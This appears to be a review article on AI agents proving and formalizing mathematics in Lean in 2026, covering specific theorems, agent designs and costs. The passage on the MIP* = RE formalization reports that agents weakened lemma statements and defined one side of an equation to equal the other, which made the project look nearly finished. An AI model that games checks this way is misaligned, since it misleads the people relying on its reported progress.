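| Allowed values | p between 1/2 and 1, γ ≥ 2 | γ ≥ 2 |
| Squared size of G after t steps | At most a constant/t^(2 − 2p) | At most a constant/t |

With p = 0.6, for example, the old bound shrinks like 1/t^0.8. Ignoring the constants, it takes 100,000 steps to fall by a factor of 10,000, while the new bound takes 10,000 steps.

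The team marked the schedule as a value the agent could change, so the agent could adjust the algorithm to suit the proof. One step of the proof relies on the inequality 18(t + γ) + 2γ² ≤ 11γ(t + γ), which holds for every t if γ is at least 2 but fails if γ is 1. If γ had been fixed at 1, the agent would have needed a different argument for this step.

The schedule that Tsoukalas and colleagues call novel has the same shape as the old one at p = 1/2, the boundary value that the earlier analysis excluded. The two schedules differ mainly in their constants. Unlike the old schedule, the new one includes a constant K, a limit on how fast the slopes of L can change, which users have to know or estimate.

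The proof differs more from the approach of Ryu and his co-authors, who treated the algorithm as a continuous motion and studied a differential equation. The agent worked directly with the algorithm's individual steps, in three stages.

1. The points never get further from a saddle point than √12 times the starting distance.
2. The distance between consecutive points shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.
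3. Rearranging the update rule gives αₜG(zₜ) = (zₜ − zₜ₊₁) + βₜ(z₀ − zₜ). Both terms on the right shrink like 1/t, and αₜ shrinks like 1/√t, so G(zₜ) shrinks like 1/√t and its square like 1/t.

Within weeks, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) extended the result to problems with constraints or regularization, a generalization that Ryu and his co-authors had suggested. Cai and Zheng kept the agent's schedule and its three stages.

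Cai and Zheng also point out that 1/t is not the best possible rate for this type of problem. Methods that combine anchoring with a look-ahead step reach 1/t² for the squared size, and no method of this kind can do better. Anchoring alone is still attractive because it needs only one gradient calculation per step and works well with noisy gradients, but the new theorem assumes exact gradients, so it doesn't cover the noisy case.

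### Algebraic geometry: counting divisors

The paper describes only one of the two open algebraic geometry problems that the agent solved. That problem concerns pure O-sequences, which we can compute by listing divisors. For example, we can start with the monomials x²y and yz² and list every monomial that divides at least one of them.

| Degree | Divisors of x²y | Further divisors of yz² | Total |
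|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 1 |
| 1 | x, y | z | 3 |
| 2 | x², xy | yz, z² | 4 |
| 3 | x²y | yz² | 2 |

The totals 1, 3, 4, 2 form a pure O-sequence. The two starting monomials are maximal, meaning they divide no other monomial on the list. The sequence is called pure because the maximal monomials all have the same degree. It has codimension 3 because there are three variables, and type 2 because there are two maximal monomials.

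A sequence is log-concave if the square of each term, apart from the first and last, is at least the product of its two neighbors. The sequence 1, 3, 4, 2 is log-concave, since 3² is more than 1 × 4 and 4² is more than 3 × 2. Many pure O-sequences are not. The main unsettled case, codimension 3 and type 2, had been open for about fifteen years. The agent proved that every pure O-sequence of this kind is log-concave.

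Its proof begins by splitting the count as in the table. The further divisors of yz² are z times the divisors of yz, which number 1, 2 and 1 by degree. For any two maximal monomials, swapped if necessary, the further divisors are a power of one variable times the divisors of a smaller monomial. The sequence is therefore the sum of two simpler ones, with the second starting at a higher degree.

Now let H(d) be the total for degree d, and call H(d) − H(d − 1) the growth at d. Some algebra turns the condition for log-concavity into

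(growth at d)² ≥ H(d − 1) × (growth at d + 1 − growth at d).

If the growth falls or stays the same, the right side is zero or negative and there is nothing to prove. In the example the growth is 2, 1 and −2, so it falls every time. For the divisors of a single monomial, the growth can rise by at most 1 from one degree to the next, so the growth of a sum of two such sequences can rise by at most 2. The proof covers rises of 1 and 2 in five cases.

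The written version takes about six pages, much longer than any of the Erdős proofs, but it uses only counting and school algebra. The hard parts are finding the split and keeping track of the cases, and Lean particularly helps with the cases.

### Graph theory: a restricted reconstruction theorem

Suppose we make one card for each vertex of a graph, showing the graph with that vertex removed and no labels on the others. The reconstruction conjecture, one of the oldest open problems in combinatorics, is that any graph with at least three vertices can be identified from its cards.

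Experiments with AlphaEvolve helped the team formulate two variants for bipartite graphs, whose vertices split into two sets with edges only between the sets. The agent proved one variant, which has much stronger assumptions than the original conjecture.

- Everyone knows which vertices belong to which side, and the cards preserve this information.
- The graph stays connected if we remove any one vertex.
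- No two vertices have the same type, where a vertex's type consists of its degree (its number of neighbors) and the degrees of its neighbors.

The assumption about types rules out every graph with a symmetry, because a symmetry moves some vertex to another of the same type. For instance, it excludes every cycle, since each vertex in a cycle has two neighbors of degree 2.

The proof also relies on the assumption. Each edge is missing from exactly two cards, so the deck determines the total number of edges. The number of edges missing from a card is the degree of the removed vertex. Comparing the degrees on the card with those in the full graph gives the degrees of that vertex's neighbors, and a similar comparison gives their types. Since no two vertices share a type, the types identify the neighbors, which determines the graph.

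The agent did not prove the team's other statement, about an algorithm for full reconstruction, but its partial proofs helped the team simplify the conjectures that AlphaEvolve had suggested. A paper on this project was in preparation in May 2026.

The agent also proved a conjecture from 1996 by Graffiti, a computer program that generates conjectures. A spanning tree of a connected graph joins all its vertices without forming a cycle, and its leaves are the vertices with only one edge in the tree. Let L be the largest number of leaves in any spanning tree. For each vertex, find the largest group of its neighbors with no edges between them, and let ℓ be the average size of these groups over all vertices. The theorem is that

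L ≥ 2(ℓ − 1).

The bound is exact for every cycle of length four or more. Each vertex has two neighbors that are not joined to each other, so ℓ = 2 and the bound is 2. Removing one edge leaves a path, which has two leaves.

The paper's main text refers to the maximum group size instead of the average, but the supplement gives the correct version. With the maximum, the bound would be false for a star with five leaves. The largest group has size 5, so the bound would be 8, but the star has only 5 leaves.

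To prove the theorem, we choose one largest group for each vertex and let c(v) be the number of chosen groups that contain v. The average of c is ℓ. If u and v are joined, no group contains both, so c(u) + c(v) is at most the number of vertices next to u or v. If we start a tree with the edge between u and v and attach all their other neighbors, its leaves are all of these vertices except u and v. We can extend this tree to a spanning tree without reducing the number of leaves, so c(u) + c(v) ≤ L + 2. The average of c over the two ends of any edge is therefore at most L/2 + 1. The last part of the proof extends this bound to the average over all vertices by passing any excess from a vertex to its neighbors.

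### Green's problem 57: checking a suggested counterexample

Problem 57 on Green's list is to determine whether two spaces of functions, both with a kind of quadratic structure, are the same. The functions assign a complex number to each element of an abelian group, which is a set with an operation much like ordinary addition.

The agent solved the unintended real-valued version but couldn't immediately solve this one. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample on the cyclic group of order 3, which consists of the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with each sum replaced by its remainder after division by 3. A function on this group is a list of three complex numbers.

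The suggestion also included a separating functional, a rule that turns each function into a number. If that number never exceeds some limit for functions in one space but exceeds it for a function in the other, the two spaces must differ. Floating-point calculations can make this look very likely, but they involve rounding and can test only some of the infinitely many functions. The team therefore stated in Lean that this counterexample works, and the agent proved it.

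People and numerical software thus did important work by turning an open-ended question into a specific claim. In the optimization project, by contrast, the agent found the schedule itself. Moritz Firsching and Bogdan Georgiev were preparing a paper on the counterexample in May 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared yet.

### Quantum optics: a limit on entangled photons

The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues wanted to know which Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) states laboratories can produce from sources that emit photons in pairs. A GHZ state of N photons with D possible modes is a superposition of D possibilities: all the photons are in the first mode, all are in the second, and so on. Experiments have reached D = 3 with three and four photons.

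Krenn and others had earlier turned the question into one about graphs. Each vertex is a path that a photon can take, each edge is a source that sends one photon into each of two paths, and colors represent modes. Experimenters keep only the events with one photon in every path. These events correspond to perfect matchings, which are sets of edges that cover every vertex exactly once.

The four-photon case can be drawn as a square with two opposite sides in red and the other two in blue. Either both red sources fire or both blue ones do, which gives a GHZ state with D = 2. Adding the two diagonals in green gives D = 3. The 2017 conjecture is that D cannot exceed 3 for four photons or 2 for any larger even number.

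Edges also carry complex weights and can have a different color at each end, so unwanted color combinations may cancel out. This makes the conjecture hard to prove. A suitable graph must satisfy Dᴺ equations. For N = D = 4, there are 256 equations in 96 unknowns, and for N = D = 10, there are ten billion in 4,500 unknowns.

In May, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that the agent had resolved several cases, including N = D = 4, 6 and 10. Their quantum optics paper has since appeared. *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States* (Krenn, Firsching and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no suitable graph exists for any even N of at least 4 if D is N or more. The agent's Lean theorem covers D = N. The case D > N follows easily, because deleting all edges with the extra colors from a suitable graph would leave a suitable graph with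 N colors.

For N = D = 4, the proof gives each color at each vertex a coefficient and uses these to form a weighted sum over all color combinations. Every perfect matching joins a chosen vertex to one of the other three. Summing over the colors at those three gives a table with three rows, one for each partner, and four columns, one for each color at the chosen vertex. Since there are more columns than rows, we can choose four coefficients, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of every row zero. Every matching then contributes zero, so the weighted sum for the whole graph is zero. The proof chooses the remaining coefficients so that the same sum is not zero for the GHZ state, which means the graph can't produce that state.

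With fewer than N colors, the table no longer has more columns than rows, so suitable coefficients may not exist. People using other AI systems soon went further.

| Date | Found with | Result for unrestricted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Computer algebra | D is at most 3 for N = 4 |
| April 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus | D is less than N for every even N ≥ 4 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, by Kenta Kitamura | D is at most N − 2 for every even N ≥ 6 |
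| September 2026 | Codex and Claude, by Rishi Rajasekaran | D is at most 2 for every even N ≥ 6 |

Rajasekaran's proof completes the proof of the conjecture. The text of the November paper still describes the range from D = 3 to N − 1 as open, but its summary table includes Rajasekaran's proof. *Unbounded GHZ dimension from fixed-order multiphoton sources* (Li and Liu, 2026) also cites it. The 2023 result had already settled N = D = 4 for complex weights, so the agent's new contribution began at six photons.

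The agent's theorem was superseded within five months. However, Krenn and colleagues describe the two later proofs as formally verified but "not human-digested". For the agent's weaker theorem, they worked out a readable argument and a physical interpretation, which physicists can use to look for ways around the limit, such as changing the sources. In November, Li and Liu answered a question from Krenn's team by showing that three-photon sources can produce GHZ states with arbitrarily large D. GPT generated all of Li and Liu's proofs.

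### Whether failed sketches help

Tsoukalas and colleagues write that their collaborators understood problems better after seeing the agent's attempts, even unsuccessful ones. They explain that experts could go straight to the remaining gaps because Lean had already checked everything else.

This benefit depends on where the gap is. If the open lemma only restates the problem, as in many of the failed Erdős runs, an expert learns almost nothing new from seeing it isolated. If the lemma is false, an expert could spend weeks trying to prove it.

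The evidence for the claim is the impressions of the collaborators, some of whom co-wrote the paper. The team did not record how many sketches were useful or how much time they saved. The clearest example is the graph reconstruction project, where failed attempts led to simpler conjectures. It shows that sketches can help, but not how often, or whether the experts would have learned as much from an attempt in ordinary language. A fair test would be to give some experts formal sketches and others ordinary-language attempts on the same unsolved problems, then compare their progress.

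## What a proof costs and which agent to use

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of an Erdős proof at a few hundred dollars, but the cost varies widely by problem. Statement 741(ii) cost less than $25 on average with every agent, while problem 152 cost up to about $1,000. The few-hundred-dollar figure covers only searches that ended in a proof, so anyone planning a search also needs to know how often each agent fails and how much the failed searches cost.

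### How the team compared the agents

The team measured cost in dollars because the agents use computing in different ways. Agent D, for instance, uses one model to write proofs and a cheaper one to rank them. The cost of a run is the number of tokens the models read and write, multiplied by Google's standard prices. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a study of simple proof agents carried out mainly at Meta, lists those prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A million tokens cost $2 to read for the first time, $0.20 to reread from a cache and $12 to write. A session that reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads two million and writes 50,000 would cost $0.20 + $0.40 + $0.60 = $1.20.

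The published costs are too low if any prompts were longer than 200,000 tokens, because Google charges up to twice as much for those and the team applied the lower rate throughout. The costs for agents B and D also exclude the cost of running AlphaProof, which the team estimates at about $60 per problem. Including it would not change the comparison beyond the margin of error.

Agents C and D made ten attempts per problem, each with ten subagents, while agents A and B made 100 attempts per problem, each with one subagent. To make the results comparable, the team divided the 100 attempts into groups and counted a group as successful if any attempt in it found a proof. A group of ten corresponds to one attempt by agent C or D.

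Grouping attempts raises the success rate considerably. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a group of ten succeeds about 65% of the time, because all ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The last column below gives agent A's actual average on six of the nine Erdős statements, as Moalla and colleagues calculated it.

| Attempts in a group | Success rate if each attempt has a 10% chance | Agent A's average on six statements |
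|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 27% | 63% |
| 6 | 47% | 76% |
| 10 | 65% | 82% |

The average success rate levels off at 82%, mainly because agent A hardly ever solved problem 125. If all six statements were equally hard, with a 36% chance of success per attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 99% of the time.

The cost of a successful group is the total spent on all its attempts by the time one of them finds a proof. If ten attempts cost money at the same rate and one succeeds after $20 has been spent on it, the proof costs $200.

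### Results on the nine statements

| Statement | A, groups of ten | B, groups of ten | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 26, variant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138, variant | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
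| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Average | 88% | 89% | 69% | 80% |

Agent A solved all nine statements, but on problem 125 only one of its ten groups of attempts found a proof, so perhaps only one of the 100 attempts succeeded. Agent D solved that problem in five of its ten attempts.

Agent D was 2 to 5 times cheaper than agents A and B on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Agent B, which adds only AlphaProof, was cheaper than agent A on 12(ii) and 125 and otherwise performed about the same. Run times followed a similar pattern, with agent D much faster on 125 and 138.

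Agent C, which has the ranked pool but not AlphaProof, did worst. On problem 125, the pool alone produced no proofs, AlphaProof alone produced two successful groups, and the two combined succeeded five times. They may work better together, perhaps because a pool of plans is more useful when AlphaProof can quickly test each plan's steps.

The team also varied the number of subagents in agent D. With three or six, it was more efficient on the easier problems but no better on the hardest. With one, it did worse than agent A.

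Using smaller, cheaper Gemini models did not save money, because they solved none of the nine problems, even when one of them, Gemini 3.0 Flash, had access to AlphaProof. The failed runs with AlphaProof alone cost about $140 in computing per problem.

### What the comparison leaves uncertain

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If agents A and D were equally good at problem 125, agent D would still lead by this much about 7% of the time, and the chance of seeing such a lead on at least one of nine problems is higher. Luck is a much less likely explanation for problem 152, where agent D succeeded once and agent A eight times. If the two were equally good at that problem, agent D would trail by this much only about 0.3% of the time.

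Leaving out failed searches distorts the costs most on these same two problems. Suppose that every attempt by agent D, and every group of ten attempts by agent A, cost $500 whether or not it succeeded. The team's method would then put the cost of every proof at $500. With failures included, a proof of problem 125 would cost $5,000 with agent A and $1,000 with agent D, while a proof of problem 152 would cost $625 with agent A and $5,000 with agent D. The published costs may therefore understate both agent D's advantage on problem 125 and its disadvantage on problem 152.

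The choice of problems limits the comparison even more. The team tested the other agents only on statements that agent D had already solved, so agent A could at best match agent D.

This choice should favor agent D, so agent A's higher average on the nine is good evidence for the simple design. But showing that agent A could have replaced agent D in the original search would have required running agent A on all 353 statements.

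The results also suggest that luck affected the total of nine. At the rates in the table, agent D would solve only about seven of the same nine statements in a second run. It might also solve some of the remaining 344 on another try. If the full set contained ten statements as hard for agent D as problem 152, a single run would solve one of them on average.

### A rerun with a better simple loop

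In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues published results for h1, their own simple loop, on six of the nine statements. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model as the original agents, and made 16 attempts at each. Like agent A, h1 edits a file, reads Lean's output and continues from a summary of what it has learned. It also has tools for searching Mathlib and testing proof fragments.

On the five statements other than problem 125, h1 solved more than agent D at well under half the cost.

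| Agent | Average success rate on five statements | Average cost of a successful search |
|---|---|---|
| A, groups of three | 75% | $191 |
| D | 76% | $317 |
| h1, single attempts | 82.5% | $121 |

Unlike Tsoukalas and colleagues, the h1 team also reports what failures cost. Its attempts on these five statements, including failures, cost an average of $138 each, or about $167 per proof.

These were long single attempts. Matching their success rate with groups of three shorter h1 attempts cost $202 per group. A long attempt lets the model switch approaches without losing the lemmas it has already proved. With larger budgets, however, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than single ones.

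Problem 125 was the exception, with all 16 of h1's attempts ending in unrecoverable Lean timeouts. Moalla and colleagues attribute this to the connection between h1 and Lean, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model could have found the proof. If we count those 16 attempts as failures, h1 averages 69% on all six statements, compared with 72% for agent D.

The h1 study also provides some evidence about problems that agent D had not already solved. Using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 settled 8 of 236 open targets from Formal Conjectures. One was another variant of problem 138, which states that W(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 2ᵏ. The 3.4% success rate is not directly comparable to agent D's 2.5% because the targets and model were different. But the result shows that a simple loop can find new proofs without a more elaborate agent first identifying which problems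 are within reach.

Simple loops also differ widely. On 100 Putnam problems, with Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 and AxProverBase, the agent built by Requena and colleagues, solved 18. On one problem, AxProverBase spent $20.01 and made 287 attempts to compile a proof, 259 of which failed because of bad imports or syntax errors. h1 solved it for $0.15, partly because it makes small edits to a file that already imports Mathlib, whereas AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof each time.

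Higher reasoning effort can make a proof cheaper. With Gemini 3.1 Pro set to low reasoning effort, h1 solved 89 of the 100 Putnam problems at an average cost of $20.63. With high effort, it solved 99 at an average of $5.34, because the model needed far fewer attempts to write Lean that compiled.

### The cost of finding a solvable problem

The headline of The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* ends with "for a few hundred dollars". That figure leaves out the 344 searches that found nothing, and the paper does not give their cost.

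If the team had spent $300 on each of the 353 statements, the total would have been about $106,000, or $11,800 per solved statement. The real figure could easily be higher, because a successful search stops early while a failed one continues to the limit of 3,000 episodes. If each failure had cost $1,000 instead of $300, the total would have been about $347,000.

Other tests have spending limits, from which we can calculate the most that each solution could have cost, failures included.

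| Search | Spending on each statement | Cost per solved statement, including failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent D, 353 Erdős statements | $300 (illustration) | $11,800 |
| Agent D, 353 Erdős statements | $300 per success, $1,000 per failure (illustration) | $38,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 68 harder Erdős statements | At most $300 | At most $10,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 492 OEIS conjectures | At most $50 | At most $167 |

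The third row uses the limit that Adamczewski and Bloom set for their benchmark. The last row uses results from Adamczewski's test, in which successful OEIS proofs by Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $10 on average. Including the failures could raise this more than tenfold, even though the model resolved 30% of the conjectures. Successes also averaged about $10 in the AlphaProof Nexus run on the same conjectures, but the team estimates that the hardest few cost up to about $50.

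For a mathematician with one problem, the relevant figure is the price of a single search, which may find nothing. A company working through a long list of problems can expect some successes, so it can use the average cost per success, including the cost of failed searches.

### How quickly the price is falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, reports that the price of reaching a fixed score on an AI benchmark has fallen about 13-fold per year, and 16- to 19-fold per year for mathematics. The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold per year, and slows to about 5-fold per year two years later.

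If costs fell 13-fold per year, a $300 proof would cost about $23 a year later, and the illustrative $106,000 search would cost about $8,000. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. The projection is especially uncertain for open problems, because the remaining ones get harder as people solve the easiest, while a benchmark's questions stay the same.

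Moalla and colleagues report costs for work closer to this kind. On 100 research problems with known solutions, also from Formal Conjectures, an earlier Google DeepMind agent solved 66 with a $100 limit per problem. h1 matched that with a $25 limit using Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with less than $9 using GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out about five months later. The newer model's tokens cost two and a half times as much, so the saving came from using fewer of them. The drop from $25 to $9 roughly matches Roodman and Bye's average rate, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

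*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold per year, while the price of running the most capable models rises 3- to 18-fold. People who attempt hard open problems usually want the most capable model, so they may solve more problems each year without spending less on each attempt.

### Choosing an agent

For a new problem, it makes sense to start with a simple loop, the strongest model available, and good tools for searching Mathlib and testing Lean code. One long attempt is a better first use of the budget than several short ones. If it fails, a few fresh attempts are worth trying before building a ranked pool or training a prover like AlphaProof.

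Problem 125 is now the main evidence for the more elaborate design. Agent D's savings on problem 138 matter less because agent A also solved it in every group of ten. A ranked pool and a prover for single goals are most likely to be worth the effort when repeated attempts break a theorem into smaller goals but can't prove all of them.

Running agents A and D on all 353 statements, with the same current model and total budget, could overturn this advice. If agent D solved several statements that agent A missed, its extra components would be worth having for searches through long lists of open problems. A cheaper test would be to fix h1's Lean timeouts and retry problem 125. Sixteen attempts capped at $300 each would cost at most $4,800. If about half succeeded, agent D would lose its clearest advantage. If they all failed for mathematical reasons, the case for its extra components would be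 much stronger.

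## Searching in Lean or proving in words first

All the agents in the cost comparison write Lean from the start. A mathematician can also ask a language model for a proof in ordinary language, then have experts check it or another agent formalize it. Both approaches produced new theorems in 2026, and formalizing a written proof became much easier over the year.

### What Lean changes during a search

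AlphaProof Nexus also does some of its reasoning in words. In the example run on problem 125 that Tsoukalas and colleagues published, Gemini reasoned for about five minutes and decided that the answer should be False before it wrote any Lean. AlphaProof then failed to prove the main lemma. Gemini judged the lemma too large and proposed looking for scales at which a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, which became the central idea of the finished proof. This plan was in words, but it came only after the failed Lean attempt had isolated the missing step.

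A model that writes only in words gets no such signal, but it can cite any published theorem.

| | Searching in Lean | Proving in words first |
|---|---|---|
| When errors come to light | At the next compile | When a referee, another model or a later formalization finds them |
| Theory missing from Mathlib | The agent has to build it during the search | The proof can cite it, but anyone who formalizes the proof has to build it |
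| Who checks the steps | Lean | Experts, or Lean after formalization |
| What people can read | Lean code, until someone translates it | A written proof, though sometimes a very bad one |
| What Lean can't rule out | The formal statement may not match the problem | The same, and the Lean proof may not match the written one |

Writing out the formal details of a proof can take more work than finding the idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their Lean benchmark may therefore understate models' mathematical ability. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem such as the Collatz conjecture, though mathematicians would often accept such a result as a final answer.

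The size of this handicap is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten results at about $2,000, or $200 each. The results settle Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183. When a pre-release version of the same model, GPT-6 Astra, had to write Lean from the start, it solved two of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 problems with a limit of $300 per problem. But OpenAI selected ten successes, and the $2,000 excludes failed attempts and formalization. A fair test would give one model the same problems and budget on both routes, with formalization included.

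### Who finds, who checks and who formalizes

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which runs on Gemini, works entirely in ordinary language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues describe in *Towards autonomous mathematics research* (2026) how it drafts a proof, looks for errors and revises. The company ran it on about 700 Erdős conjectures, and experts then had to judge which answers were correct and new.

For OpenAI's ten August results, the model found the arguments, people wrote the manuscripts with its help, and in an added final step the model formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI credits the arguments to the model and takes responsibility for the manuscripts' correctness.

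Other systems specialize in Lean. Aristotle, made by the company Harmonic, can search for a proof or translate an English one into Lean. In a forum thread started by cod1r, a commenter who claims to work at Harmonic says Aristotle has a good chance of translating an English proof if the proof is correct. If the translation fails, the proof may be wrong or just laborious to formalize. Kevin Barreto used Aristotle together with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on Erdős problem 728.

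Gauss, the AI translator from Math, Inc., helped people formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in eight dimensions. The idea came from Viazovska, not from Gauss.

Axiom Math's AxiomProver is closer to AlphaProof Nexus. It translates a problem stated in words into Lean and develops the proof there, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). People then write the articles, and five journals had accepted some of them by May 2026.

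A model can also alternate between words and Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that many of Claude's recent new results were formalized in parallel with their proofs. Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations.

### The large results of 2026

| Result | Where the idea came from | What happened in Lean |
|---|---|---|
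| OpenAI's ten results, August | The model's written arguments | The same model formalized them afterwards |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Andrew Wiles's proof of 1995, in a later simplified version | Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days |
| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 AI agents, apparently in words | GPT-6 Astra formalized the proof in 17 hours |
| OpenAI's October release | A model, mostly from a single prompt; words or Lean not stated | Many Lean proofs still lacked a strict check in mid-November |
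| Classification of finite simple groups, October | A human proof of about 15,000 pages | Dozens of agents formalized it in 24 days |
| A theorem behind MIP* = RE | A published human proof | Agents wrote 126,367 lines in 63 days |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Levent Alpöge's work with Claude; words or Lean not stated | Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean |

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company asked some groups of agents to prove that this cannot happen and others to prove that it can. The company passed the most useful insights between groups, and after 88 hours one group proved that infinite speeds can occur if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Formalization added 17 hours, about a sixth of the total. The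 agents could run code, but OpenAI does not say whether they used Lean during the search. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

Missing theory is a much smaller obstacle than it was. In formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, agents showed that they can now translate into Lean a proof that depends on decades of theory. They wrote 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, so they built far more theory than they found there. According to Anthropic's technical report, people occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalize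 the same theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

The run used about six billion output tokens. At Google's price for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $12 per million output tokens, that would cost $72,000, excluding input. An agent with a budget of a few hundred dollars per problem can't build theory on this scale while it is still looking for an idea.

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. In a discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2024), a participant thought it hopeless for people to formalize such a long proof and proposed it as a standard challenge for AI. Two years later, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its agents had formalized the proof. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

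These projects make it more practical to start in words and formalize later. That order is probably better for a single hard problem that relies on a lot of modern theory, because the laborious formal work can wait until there is an argument worth formalizing. Starting in Lean still makes sense for short questions about whole numbers or graphs, and for long lists of problems whose proofs no expert has time to check.

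### When the Lean proof departs from the written one

Formalizing a proof can reveal mistakes that experts missed. The theorem MIP* = RE concerns a referee who questions two provers that share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. It implies that the provers can convince the referee that a computer program eventually halts, whenever it does. An error in a test the referee originally used affected the first proof and several other papers, so the researchers who proved the theorem replaced the test. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, formalized the hundred-page proof that the replacement works. They corrected two conditions in the published theorem and several error bounds, and improved the final bound. Thomas Vidick has since used their library to complete a formal proof of all of MIP* = RE.

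Their records also show how a translation can go wrong. On 29 April, 114 of the 283 target declarations were not fully formalized, even though the project looked almost finished, with only one `sorry` left. Agents had changed some statements to make them easier to prove. One lemma needed an object close to a given quantum measurement, but an early Lean version accepted an object on an unrelated space. One equation held only because an agent had defined one side to equal the other. As the team restored the intended statements, the number of gaps rose to ten, and the last one closed on 23 May.

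A weakened lemma can't make Lean accept a false final theorem, but it can waste weeks because the next step needs the original version. It is also a problem for anyone who wants Lean to confirm a particular written proof, because the final theorem and every important intermediate statement have to match that proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written proof (summarized in Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The theorem is still true if its Lean statement is right, but readers can't use the Lean check to settle doubts about a step in the written proof. The ordinary-language proofs from AlphaProof Nexus could similarly fail to match its Lean proofs.

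A written proof also doesn't guarantee that people can follow the argument. By 22 August, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up under a smooth force. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster called the first version a language model wrote "the most horrendous I have ever read". Tao (2026) notes that the two spent weeks reworking the AI-written material into an acceptable form. Lean had confirmed that the proof was correct while they were still trying to make it readable.

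### Can Lean decide which proofs deserve human review?

Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that formal verification can decide which proofs merit human review. Alpöge's announcement on 20 November illustrates the appeal. He released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which nobody could have refereed in a reasonable time. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof of the original hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

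On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil reported about eight hours after posting the draft that several readers had used AI models to identify problems in it. Language models can therefore help screen written proofs too, but a person still has to decide whether a reported problem is real.

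Buckmaster also used Lean to decide what to release. In September, he published three results with Lean-verified proofs and held back a fourth because its verification had not finished, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

These cases support the claim for proofs that pass. Experts can study the ideas without spending months checking whether the theorem is true. But Lean can't rank the proofs it accepts, so it doesn't help experts choose which of the hundreds of results in OpenAI's October release to read. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes mentions two on the Kakeya conjecture, which is about the space needed to turn a needle in every direction. Hong Wang won a Fields Medal this year largely for proving the standard three-dimensional version, so experts would want to read these two results whether or not Lean had accepted them.

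The check also takes some human effort. On 12 November, five weeks after the release, Buzzard observed that nobody had yet run the strict tests on many of OpenAI's Lean proofs.

Failure in Lean is a much weaker reason to ignore a proof. When Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, it contained a serious gap that took him a year to fix. Lean would have rejected that version, but the proof was still well worth an expert's time. A correct proof could also fail because nobody has formalized the theory it needs. Lean is therefore a good filter for large numbers of AI attempts on minor problems, where missing a correct proof does little harm. On major problems, an expert should sometimes read an argument that Lean has not accepted.

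### Whether specialized provers will matter less

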